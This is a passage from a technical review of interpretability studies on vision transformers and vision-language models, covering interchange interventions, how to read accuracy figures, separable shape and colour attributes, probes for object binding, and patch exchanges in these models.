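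### Keeping altered vectors realistic

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the *Counterfactual Latent loss* to the search. For each exchange, they collect real inputs that already have the variable values the exchange should produce, and average their vectors to get a target c. The loss becomes

L = L_DAS + ε ( ½ ‖h* − c‖² − ½ cos(h*, c) )

The first term in the brackets measures the distance between the altered vector and the target. The second rewards vectors that point in the same direction, and ε sets the strength of the penalty.

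They applied this to the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca. With a small ε, the altered vectors moved closer to natural ones and accuracy did not drop. In a simulated task with ten classes, they replaced the usual loss with a version of the penalty that applies only to the exchanged subspaces. The distance between the altered and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

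The penalty does not distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and the altered vector may still activate an otherwise unused pathway even when the distance is small. Grant and colleagues have tested the modified version only on simple simulated data.

Lepori and colleagues' artificial images are well suited to this approach. After turning an orange star brown inside the network, researchers could draw a brown star in the same place in the image and compare the two sets of patch vectors. Lepori and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They shuffle source patches during training, which makes unnatural combinations more likely unless every patch encodes the attribute in the same way.

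### What an accuracy of 80% can mean

IIA is an average over exchanges, so very different networks can have the same score. The table shows three ways to reach 80% when random guessing would score 50%.

| How well the algorithm describes the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every exchange has an 80% chance of success | 0.8 |
| It holds for 80% of pairs, and the other exchanges always fail | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
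| It holds for 60% of pairs, and the other exchanges succeed half the time | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 |

The share of pairs on which an exchange works reliably also differs from the share of inputs the algorithm describes. If an exchange works reliably only when the algorithm describes both the base and the source, and the two are drawn independently, 60% of pairs corresponds to about 77% of inputs.

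Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, argue that partial accuracy can mean a network processes different inputs in different ways. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, each between 1 and 10, then used DAS to look for each number, the sum of each pair, and the total.

The three numbers could be found separately up to layer 4, but only their total remained by layer 11. In the layers between, the separate numbers and the two-number sums had intermediate accuracy, and X + Y was the most accurate of those sums. The algorithm that stores only the total had perfect accuracy at every layer, but this is little evidence that the network had already added the numbers, because exchanging everything that determines the answer produces the source's answer either way.

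One solution is to combine several algorithms and assign each input to one of them. If none of them describes an input well, that input is assigned to a trivial algorithm with no intermediate steps. Assigning more inputs to the trivial algorithm raises accuracy but leaves more of the network's behaviour unexplained. In an arithmetic task and a logic task, combinations explained more inputs than single algorithms at every level of accuracy.

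*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead starts from the results of individual exchanges and groups the inputs for which they succeed. These groups can suggest what a new candidate algorithm should explain, whereas combining algorithms requires several candidates in advance.

The 50% accuracy in the vision study's deeper layers on RMTS may be a misleading average of this kind, in which copied answers succeed for half of the pairs. Intermediate scores in other layers or encoders could have similar causes. For example, exchanging colours might work for red and blue but fail for two similar greens, or exchanging shapes might fail when an object is divided unevenly among its patches.

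Exchanges that should change "same" to "different" are also easier than the reverse. If all of the easy exchanges and 60% of the hard ones succeed, accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each is 80%. Lepori and colleagues plot accuracy by attribute and layer, so their plots do not show how accuracy varies with the particular colours, shapes or positions.

### Checks for a vision experiment

The table lists checks that address these objections and whether Lepori and colleagues report them.

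| Check | What it helps to rule out | Reported in the vision study? |
|---|---|---|
| Test on pairs made from new images | Memorising the training pairs | Yes |
| Test on shapes and colours that the search has not seen | A rotation that works only for familiar values | No |
| Use vectors from the wrong source object | Success from any change to the vector | Yes, accuracy did not rise above chance |
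| Intervene on the residual stream | Effects in an MLP that the network bypasses | Yes |
| Compare with exchanging whole vectors | A subspace that works only through a dormant direction | No |
| Identify which later heads read the subspace | A subspace that the network's comparison doesn't use | No |
| Search an untrained network of the same size | Success from accidental structure | No, although a network without pretraining gave weak results after learning the task |
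| Compare altered vectors with those of real objects | Internal states that no image produces | No |
| Place the altered object beside all 16 colours | A vector that matches more than one colour | No |
| Sort successes and failures by input | An algorithm that holds for only some inputs | No |

Most of the missing checks could reuse the trained rotations and masks. Testing unseen shapes and colours or an untrained network would require new searches, but researchers could limit these to the early layers, where the original exchanges succeeded.

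## Whether separable attributes go with better generalisation

A network that compares shapes and colours separately should be able to handle a red star it has never seen, if it has learned red from other objects and stars in other colours. To look for this benefit, Lepori and colleagues checked whether encoders with more successful shape and colour exchanges also generalised better, and they trained new networks with extra losses that encourage separation.

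### Training on 32 of the 256 objects

The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained encoders and one network with random starting weights on images in which each of the 16 shapes appears in only two colours, so training covered 32 of the 256 possible combinations. One test set contained new images of these combinations. Another contained combinations withheld from training, though each shape and colour had appeared in other combinations. A third used new shapes and colours. The table gives the accuracies for the first two test sets.

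| Pretraining | Discrimination, seen | Discrimination, unseen | RMTS, seen | RMTS, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet classification | 95.7% | 95.7% | 92.3% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 92.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the discrimination task, accuracy was almost the same on unseen combinations as on seen ones. In RMTS, accuracy on unseen combinations was lower by 8.3 percentage points for the ImageNet encoder, 9.5 for DINO and 1.7 for DINOv2, but did not fall for CLIP. MAE's accuracy did not fall either, but it was already low on the combinations it had seen.

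For the pretrained encoders, five of the ten pairs of accuracies are identical to a tenth of a point. That is a surprising coincidence for different sets of images, so some entries may be copying errors.

On new shapes and colours, the CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches scored 98.0% in discrimination and 86.2% in RMTS. The same encoder trained on all 256 combinations scored 95.8% and 90.5%, so seeing more combinations helped with new objects only in RMTS, the harder task.

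### Exchange accuracy and test accuracy

Lepori and colleagues then ran DAS on these networks, averaged the best exchange accuracies for shape and for colour, and plotted the result against test accuracy. Networks with higher exchange accuracy tended to do better in both tasks and on all three test sets. The researchers report no correlation coefficient, error bars or significance test.

The discrimination plot has only six networks. The RMTS plot has five, because the researchers left out the network without pretraining, which performed at chance. With five networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. In discrimination, the network without pretraining scores almost 19 points below the next lowest on unseen combinations, so it alone could account for much of the trend.

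The trend also appears for combinations the networks had seen. Exchange accuracy may therefore reflect how well a network has learned the task in general rather than how well it handles new combinations. The drop from seen to unseen combinations would measure generalisation more specifically. MAE is a possible counterexample, since it showed no drop in RMTS even though exchanges work less well on it than on CLIP.

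The way the researchers measured the two accuracies also links them, because a network that often gets ordinary images wrong will fail many exchanges too. Some of the images used to train the exchanges also show combinations withheld from the network. These images did not change the network's weights, so they cannot have raised its test accuracy. But a network that represents an unfamiliar red star badly will supply poor values when that star is the source, and will also do poorly on test images of red stars. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the correlation with performance on unseen combinations "not extremely surprising".

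A stricter comparison would take source objects only from the 32 familiar combinations and count only exchanges between images that the network classifies correctly.

### The amount and variety of pretraining data

CLIP and DINOv2, the two encoders with the most pretraining data, also did best on unseen combinations in RMTS. More data could improve both separation and accuracy without one causing the other. However, the amount of data does not explain the order of the remaining three, since the ImageNet encoder did slightly worse than DINO and MAE even though its pretraining set was 11 times the size of theirs.

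The variety of attribute combinations in the training images may matter more than the number of images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained convolutional networks from scratch to name two attributes of an image and controlled which combinations appeared in training. With up to four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on unseen ones. Adding new combinations helped much more. Once training covered more than three quarters of the combinations, the networks' vectors were close to a sum of one part per attribute, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets. Larger image collections usually contain more combinations, so comparing CLIP, DINOv2 and the others does not separate the effects of number and variety.

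Uselis and colleagues also proved that if the vectors are exact sums, and the parts are sufficiently independent of each other, two combinations per attribute value are enough to train a linear classifier that handles all the rest. A small example shows why. If v is the vector for an object, then

v(red cross) = v(blue cross) + v(red star) − v(blue star)

The three vectors on the right determine the one on the left, so a classifier can learn what it needs without seeing a red cross. This works only if the seen combinations form a connected chain. If stars and crosses appear only in red and blue, and circles and squares only in green and yellow, no such sum gives a green star.

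This may help explain how CLIP reached 98.3% on unseen combinations in RMTS after learning from two colours per shape. However, the proof applies to a linear classifier on fixed vectors, and fine-tuning changes the vectors.

### Comparisons across more encoders

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) found a similar relationship in a larger study, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, which used a different measure of separation and covered many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, including DINOv3. For each encoder, they calculated the share of variation in the image vectors that a sum of separate attribute vectors could explain. This share was about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. They then trained linear probes on 10% of the attribute combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Encoders with a higher share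 had more accurate probes on all three datasets.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the relationship. It considers a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on some of the combinations of attributes that each have two values. If the classifier is always right on the remaining combinations, and its probabilities do not depend on which permitted set of combinations it was trained on, then the vectors must be sums of one part per attribute. The change between the two values of one attribute must also be perpendicular to the change for any other. In the pretrained encoders, the average cosine similarity between changes in different attributes was about 0.1, close to the 0 of perpendicular changes, compared with 0.32 in an encoder with random weights.

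Uselis and colleagues say that requiring the probabilities never to change is an idealisation. Their theorem also concerns linear classifiers, whereas a vision transformer applies several non-linear layers to its patch vectors before producing an output, so a network could in principle handle new combinations without separating attributes in this way at layer 3. The study involved no interventions, so it cannot show whether the encoders' own later layers use the separation.

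Some other measures of how vectors are arranged barely predict performance. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested 26 encoders on finding the image with the same shapes in the same positions as a query image, but in different colours. Three measures of how evenly the vectors spread out had correlations of 0.02 to 0.11 with accuracy. A measure of how many independent ways an encoder's output responds to small changes in the image had a correlation of 0.69.

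The encoders also ranked differently. CLIP with 16-pixel patches scored 13.8%, below MAE (18.2%) and DINOv2 (30.2%) at the same model size. Chung and Kim used the encoders without fine-tuning, so CLIP's success on the same-different tasks may depend partly on what it learns during fine-tuning.

### Predicting behaviour without explaining it

Even a strong correlation across many networks would not show that separable attributes cause better generalisation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one that counts opening and closing brackets and one that checks whether they are properly nested. Certain attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which networks would apply the nesting rule to strings where the two rules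 disagree. But when the researchers disabled the attention heads with these patterns, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule.

Exchange accuracy, unlike an attention pattern, is measured by intervening on the network. But a successful exchange in one network does not show that the exchanged subspace is why that network generalises better than another.

Comparing images within a single network would avoid differences in pretraining. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did something similar with text in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used DAS to locate a variable in a language model, inserted its value from a new input into inputs the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the model's answer then matched its answer to the new input. On unfamiliar kinds of input, this check predicted correct answers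 better than the model's confidence or ordinary probes did, with an average improvement of 13.84% on a standard measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The same approach could work for images. Researchers could insert the colour of an unfamiliar red star into many base images that CLIP classifies correctly. If failed insertions predicted CLIP's errors on red stars, the amount of pretraining could not explain the link, because all the results would come from one network.

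### Training a network to separate shape and colour

Lepori and colleagues also tried to produce the separation directly. They trained vision transformers from random weights on the 32 combinations and added one or both of two losses to the usual loss for wrong answers.

The *disentanglement loss* acts on the patch vectors at layer 3. One probe has to predict the object's shape from one half of the vector, for example the first 384 of its 768 numbers, and another has to predict its colour from the other half:

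L = CE( shape probe on h₁ … h₃₈₄, true shape ) + CE( colour probe on h₃₈₅ … h₇₆₈, true colour )

The probes train together with the network. Gradients pass through them into the earlier layers, which pushes the network to put shape in one half and colour in the other.

The *pipeline loss* rewards attention within each object in layers 3 to 5 and between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For RMTS, it also rewards attention between the two pairs in layers 8 and 9. This roughly matches the order in which these types of attention peak in the fine-tuned CLIP encoder. Before training, the researchers randomly picked 4, 6 or 8 heads in each of these layers, and they applied the loss only to those heads. The loss does not require an exact pattern for any of the three types of attention.

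| Task | Added loss | Training images | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Discrimination | Pipeline | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| RMTS | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
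| RMTS | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss alone was enough for a network to learn the discrimination task, but RMTS needed both. With only the pipeline loss, the RMTS network reached 66.1% accuracy on its training images but was at chance on new ones, so it had memorised some of the training images.

For RMTS with both losses, the paper's main results list 94.1% on seen combinations, but a later table that tests each component lists 91.4% for what appears to be the same condition. Both tables list 77.4% on unseen combinations, so one of the seen-combination figures may have its digits swapped. The tables also differ on the disentanglement loss alone, with 54.4% in one and 49.4% in the other. With either set of figures, RMTS stays near chance with one loss and becomes learnable with both.

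The later table also shows which parts of the pipeline loss matter in RMTS.

| Losses in RMTS | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.4% | 77.4% |
| Without attention within objects | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| Without attention between pairs | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Without attention between the objects of a pair | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| Without disentanglement | 50.1% | 50.1% |

Rewarding attention within objects adds little once the disentanglement loss is present. This may be because each patch already has to predict the shape of its whole object, which encourages the network to combine information from the object's patches.

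### What the added losses can explain

These experiments change how a network trains and measure the effect, so they are stronger evidence of a cause than the comparison between encoders. They show that the added losses improve learning, but it is less clear that the disentanglement loss helps by separating shape from colour, because it also trains the network with labels for the shape and colour of every object. Without this loss, the only label for each image is "same" or "different". A control network could be trained with the same shape and colour labels, but with both probes reading the whole vector. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the labels rather than the separation.

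In a comparison of this kind, Geiger and colleagues tested their 2021 method for training a network to match an algorithm against two alternatives, which were training the network to predict additional labels derived from the same algorithm and adding training examples generated from it. Their method did better than either alternative on tests of systematic generalisation. This suggests that imposing a structure can help beyond the information in the labels, although the networks and tasks were different from those considered here.

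The disentanglement loss does not guarantee separation either. It rewards shape information in one half of the vector but does not penalise colour information there. With only 32 combinations in training, both probes could also succeed if the network learned a separate code for each combination, since each code would correspond to one shape and one colour. Swapping one half of the vector between two images would test whether the attributes are separate.

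In discrimination, the disentanglement loss raised accuracy slightly more than the pipeline loss on seen combinations, but left it 6.2 points lower on unseen ones, where separate attributes should help most. The model may have learned a code for each combination. Or the attributes may have been separate, but the later layers learned a comparison that did not extend to new combinations. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) shows theoretically that disentangled representations are not sufficient for such generalisation.

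The pretrained encoders may succeed for reasons other than separable attributes. They learned from much larger image collections and could have acquired many features that help with comparing objects. In RMTS, the network with both added losses was about as accurate as DINO on seen combinations, but its 77.4% accuracy on unseen ones was lower than every pretrained encoder's. Imposing separation at layer 3 therefore does not reproduce all the benefits of pretraining.

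Researchers could test whether CLIP depends on separation by fine-tuning it with a loss that mixes shape and colour in the early layers, while keeping its accuracy on familiar combinations high. If its accuracy on unseen combinations fell much further than that of a control network fine-tuned with an equally strong but unrelated loss, this would be direct evidence that CLIP generalises because it keeps the two attributes separate.

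## Evidence from decoding object membership and binding

Most studies of how vision transformers represent objects read information from the internal vectors without changing them. Their probes can often recover which patches belong to the same object, or which colour goes with which shape. A case where researchers both read a judgement and tried to change it is a useful starting point for judging how much these results add to the exchange experiments.

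### Reading and changing the same judgement

Lepori and colleagues did both in the RMTS task, with a linear probe for whether one pair of objects matched. The probe computes one score for "same" and one for "different". The weights behind each score form a direction in the residual stream, d_same or d_diff. To make a matching pair count as mismatched, the researchers added the second direction to the vectors at its patches:

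h* = h + d_diff

For a mismatched pair they added d_same. Changing the judgement on one pair should reverse the network's answer.

In the CLIP encoder, the probe stayed accurate from layer 5 onwards, but the intervention worked reliably only at layer 5. As a control, the researchers added the direction a pair already had, such as d_same for a matching pair. This had little effect at any layer.

The intervention shows that the network still uses the judgement at the object patches at layer 5. The judgement may stay decodable after that only because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. That output remains there unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

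The interventions could fail even if the later layers use the judgement. The probe may find a direction in those layers that differs from the one the network uses. The added vector may also be too short, because the researchers used the probe's weights without rescaling them. If patch vectors grow longer with depth, adding the same vector has less effect. Lepori and colleagues report tests at half and double strength only for the DINO and ImageNet encoders, where neither helped much.

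The intervention also worked very well on DINOv2 but much less well on DINO, MAE and the ImageNet encoder. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these three models do not use one direction for "same" and one for "different" across all objects.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li and colleagues trained probes on frozen encoders to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. They used photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. Each image was 518 by 518 pixels, which gives 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. In each pass through the data, they drew 64 patches per image and trained on the pairs among them.

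For patch vectors x and y, they compared these three probes, among others:

Linear: σ( w·x + w·y + b )

Diagonal quadratic: σ( Σ wᵢ xᵢ yᵢ + b )

Quadratic: σ( xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b )

The sigmoid σ turns the score into a probability. W₁ and W₂ each have k rows, where k is much smaller than the dimension of the vectors. Each row of W₂ equals the matching row of W₁ or its negative, so swapping x and y does not change the result.

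The quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. Li and colleagues take its advantage over the linear probe as a sign that the encoder represents membership in quadratic form. But a linear probe would fail no matter how the encoder represented membership. Suppose w·x is p for every patch of object A and q for every patch of object B. Leaving out b, two patches of A score 2p, two patches of B score 2q, and one of each scores p + q. The mixed pair's score is halfway between the other two, so no threshold can put both same-object pairs above it and the mixed pair below.

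Multiplying the two patches' values solves this problem. If a direction has the value +1 for patches of A and −1 for patches of B, the product is 1 for two patches of the same object and −1 for one patch of each.

The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies matching coordinates of the original vectors, while the full quadratic probe can compare the vectors along any directions. The full probe did better, which suggests that information about membership is spread across many coordinates. Comparing the vectors directly also worked better than first assigning each patch to an object and then comparing the assignments.

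The quadratic form suits attention because an attention head compares patches in the same way. Apart from scaling and constant terms, its score for two patches before the softmax is

xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

W_Q produces the query for the patch that is attending, and W_K produces the key for each patch it can attend to. A head with suitable weights could therefore attend from one patch to others in the same object.

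It is less clear whether existing heads do this. Li and colleagues used the next layer's query and key matrices as a probe, but these decoded membership less well than the trained quadratic probe. They also compared attention weights with the probe's scores on an image of two identical cars and a boat. The correlations in the middle layers were 0.16 and 0.20, so the scores accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues interpret these correlations as evidence that attention uses the membership signal, but attention weights and probe scores could both depend on something else, such as how similar the patches look.

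### Accuracy across encoders

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The last column shows how much of the remaining 27.4% each quadratic probe got right.

| Encoder | Highest accuracy | Gain over baseline (points) | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 54% |
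| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% |
| ImageNet classification, Large | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% |
| MAE, Large | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% |

MAE's result is even weaker than its gain suggests. Li and colleagues also tested a rule that labels two patches "same" if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold, which is the rule's only learned parameter. It reached 77.16%, slightly more than the trained probe on MAE.

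The researchers conclude that encoders acquire object binding from particular kinds of pretraining, not from the architecture alone. But the comparison favours DINOv2 in one respect, because DINOv2 processed each 518-pixel image whole while CLIP processed it as several separate 224-pixel crops. A patch in one crop could not receive information from the rest of the image. This may have lowered CLIP's score, and the other encoders' scores if they also processed images as crops.

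### The ablation and what it leaves open

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of disturbing the signal. They assumed that each patch vector is the sum of a feature part and a binding part, and used the trained probe's weights to extract the binding part. At layer 18 of 24 in DINOv2-Large, they shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image. They then retrained simple classifiers to label the image's regions by category (semantic segmentation) or to separate individual objects (instance segmentation), and scored both tasks by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

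| Binding parts shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |

Shuffling lowered both segmentation scores and raised the loss from DINO's pretraining objective. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced each patch's binding part with the average for its object, using the human-drawn outlines. This raised instance segmentation to 37.02% but lowered semantic segmentation slightly, to 43.59%. Mixing the average equally with the original binding part improved both scores over the unmodified model, to 36.37% and 44.91%.

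These interventions don't isolate object membership. The part that the probe extracts may also contain information about category, colour or position, which shuffling would also disturb. Li and colleagues report no control that shuffles an equally large part of the vector along other directions. The improvement from averaging is unsurprising because the outlines give the network correct information about the objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that object binding affects performance on later tasks.

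Researchers could test a more specific prediction with an interchange intervention. In an image of two identical cars, they could replace the binding part of one patch in the left car with that of the matching patch in the right car. If the network uses this part to group patches, a segmentation classifier trained beforehand should assign the altered patch to the right car.

### Distance, category and continuous outlines

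A probe can score well on membership without recognising whole objects, since nearby patches often belong together. Singal examined how the probability of a "same" answer changes with the distance d between two patches of one object, and fitted the curve

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

On photographs from the COCO dataset, λ was about 5.5 patch widths for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP. Over that distance, the part that declines falls to about 37% of its starting value. For DINOv3, the average probability of "same" for two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On average, the probe therefore rated these distant pairs as slightly more likely to be "different" than "same".

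Singal also found that the probe confused two objects more often when they belonged to the same category. The difference was 12 to 13 percentage points in DINOv2 and DINOv3, compared with about 5 to 6 points for a simple measure of vector similarity. The probe may therefore rely partly on object category to decide whether two things are the same object.

Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. It separated the individual cars best in the middle layers and increasingly grouped all the cars together in later layers. Position embeddings are essential for separating the identical cars because, as Li and colleagues prove, attention gives two identical patches identical outputs if their position embeddings are also the same.

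In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) investigated how encoders produce the membership signal. They trained quadratic probes on images of two identical blobs, so colour and shape could not distinguish the objects. The probes were more accurate on intact blobs than on blobs whose outlines were broken up by rotating or rearranging patches. Accuracy on the scrambled blobs was still far above the 50.1% baseline, so a continuous outline is only one of the cues.

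The researchers then found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when the outline continues smoothly into it. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages often reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. This is causal evidence that the heads help build the signal, but the researchers measured the effect on a probe, so it does not show that the encoder uses the signal.

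### Object structure in patch similarities

Some object information is visible without a trained probe. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) computed the similarity between every two patches in each attention head. They did this separately for the patches' queries, keys and values (the content that the head passes on), then averaged the results for each head. They sorted all the heads into five groups by these similarity patterns and chose the group with the most heads from the final layer.

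Using the selected heads improved TokenCut, an existing method that draws a box around an object without labels. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box is more than half of their combined area. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, the share of images with a correct box rose from 16.2% to 25.7% for DINOv2 and from 26.0% to 30.8% for DINOv3. Using only the selected heads in DINOv3's final layer gave 27.5%, so most of its improvement came from earlier layers.

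This method separates foreground from background but does not reliably separate one object from another. *Objects as Addresses* tests that harder distinction in eight encoders. It compares patches from objects of the same category and matches same-object and different-object pairs for distance and direction, so neither category nor proximity can show whether two patches belong to the same object.

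The score is the probability that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so chance is 0.5. Similarity between residual stream vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63. The best comparisons based on queries, keys or attention weights scored 0.62 to 0.81, using heads the researchers had selected on other images.

On one set of photographs, MAE's attention weights scored a surprising 0.81, the highest of the eight encoders, while its residual vectors scored 0.62. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so the residual vectors must contain this information in some form. This suggests that the weak results of Li and colleagues' probe do not mean MAE lacks information about individual objects. The two studies used different model sizes and images, so their scores are not directly comparable.

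The researchers also intervened on one DINOv2 head. They identified the part of a query that directs attention to a region of the image. In 215 photographs, they took this part from the query of a patch on one person and inserted it into the query of a patch on another. The head's attention moved towards the first person, while equally large changes in other directions had little effect. Later heads that distinguish individuals still favoured the original person. The edit therefore controlled where one head attended but did not change which person the network as a whole associated with the patch.

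### Which colour goes with which shape?

Knowing which patches belong to an object does not tell us which features belong together. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines feature binding using a feature list F, which records the colours and shapes present, and an object list O, which records their combinations. Swapping the colours of a red square and a blue circle changes O but not F.

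The binding information in a representation Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the object list before seeing Z, measured in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. This total includes information about the features. The object list determines the feature list, so subtracting the feature information leaves the information about how features are paired:

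I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Huang and colleagues use a probe's cross-entropy loss to estimate the uncertainty about O that remains given Z. An imperfect probe can only overestimate this uncertainty, so the estimate of I(O; Z) is a lower bound. The estimate for pairing, which subtracts I(F; Z) from I(O; Z), may not be a lower bound, because a weak feature probe makes I(F; Z) too small and the difference too large.

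Their main test used images of 18 objects that combine six colours with six shapes, chosen from eight of each. The object list contains 39.9 bits, with 7.0 bits about the features and 32.9 about how they are paired. The table gives the results for DINOv2-Large.

| Source and probe | Object list (bits) | Share | Pairing (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, linear | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.3 | 0.8% |
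| Class token, quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Class token, deep network | 19.4 | 48.5% | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All patches, attention and quadratic | 36.8 | 92.2% | 31.0 | 94.1% |

A linear probe on the class token identified features well, removing 70.4% of the baseline's errors, but recovered almost nothing about their pairing. A sum of separate codes would give this result. If every object contributes s(shape) + c(colour), then

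s(square) + c(red) + s(circle) + c(blue) = s(square) + c(blue) + s(circle) + c(red)

The sum is the same for both pairings. The class token must contain more than such a sum, because the quadratic probe recovered 12.5 bits of pairing information.

The 94.1% score for the patches shows that the final patch vectors preserve the pairings in a readable form, but it does not establish that the encoder combined the features into objects. The attention probe can use location to recover a pairing, by looking for a place where red and square occur together. The original pixels also determine every pairing, and Huang and colleagues prove that later processing can preserve or lose this information but never add to it.

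The researchers also varied how much objects hid one another in rendered 3D scenes. From the class token and the average of the patches, the probe recovered 45.0% of the pairing information when objects overlapped most and 58.7% when they overlapped least. On two sets of real photographs from Visual Genome, it recovered between 39.9% and 47.0% for DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP.

Huang and colleagues note that their probes measure readable information, which the model may not use. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* addresses this limitation for object order by following its probes with exchanges.

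### Grouping, binding and separable attributes

Patch grouping, feature binding and separable attributes can each exist without the other two. The table describes three imaginary networks processing a red star beside a blue cross. Each network's vectors contain only the information listed.

| What the vectors contain | Which patches belong together? | Which colour goes with which shape? | Can colour change without shape? |
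|---|---|---|---|
| An object number at each patch | Yes | No | No |
| One class-token code for "red star" and another for "blue cross" | No | Yes | No |
| A class token that sums separate codes for star, cross, red and blue | No | No | Yes |

A network that stores only object numbers has grouped the patches but discarded their colours and shapes. One that stores a single code for each combination of colour and shape preserves the pairing but does not separate the two attributes. If the network instead adds together separate codes for the colours and shapes, replacing the code for red with one for green leaves both shapes intact, but the sum does not record which shape was red.

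How encoders rank can also depend on the measurement. DINOv2-Large did better than the large CLIP encoder on patch membership (90.2% against 82.9%), but CLIP did better on feature binding in images with seven colours and seven shapes (47.7% of the pairing information against 41.8%).

Lepori and colleagues' exchange experiment changes the colour of one particular object, so it can succeed only if the network associates the colour with that object's location. That requires more than the separability in the table, but it does not require a code for which object each patch belongs to. A colour exchange at one of two identical red stars could succeed even if the patches of both stars carried the same codes.

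## Patch exchanges in vision-language models

Exchanging an object's patches changes a network's answer only if later layers take the relevant information from those patches. In models that answer questions about images, the source of that information depends on the question. One model takes an object's colour from the object's own patches, but several take the order of objects largely from vectors that also cover the background. Exchanging only the objects' patches can therefore leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses information about their order.

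### From the image to the answer

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, with a language model that produces the answer. An adapter converts the encoder's patch vectors to the length that the language model uses. In most designs, the converted vectors join the words of the prompt in a single sequence. LLaMA-3.2 11B instead combines the outputs of six encoder layers and feeds them into every fourth layer of the language model, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* describes. Researchers have to adapt their interventions to each design. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for four model families.

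Some models also merge patches before they reach the language model. The encoder of Qwen2-VL, a family of open models, uses 14-pixel patches and merges each two-by-two block, so the language model receives one vector for every 28 by 28 pixels. An object of 56 by 56 pixels covers 16 patches in the encoder but only four *image positions*, the places in the language model's sequence that hold these merged vectors.

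The model generates its answer from the last position of the prompt, so attention has to bring visual information there. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models on 100 samples each to find which positions matter when an image conflicts with what the language suggests. Exchanging only the text positions changed 0% to 2% of answers. Exchanging only the image positions produced 97% to 101% of the effect of a full exchange in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, but 70% in Qwen2-VL. These exchanges covered the whole image, so they do not show which parts of it the models used.

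### A position code that links shape and colour

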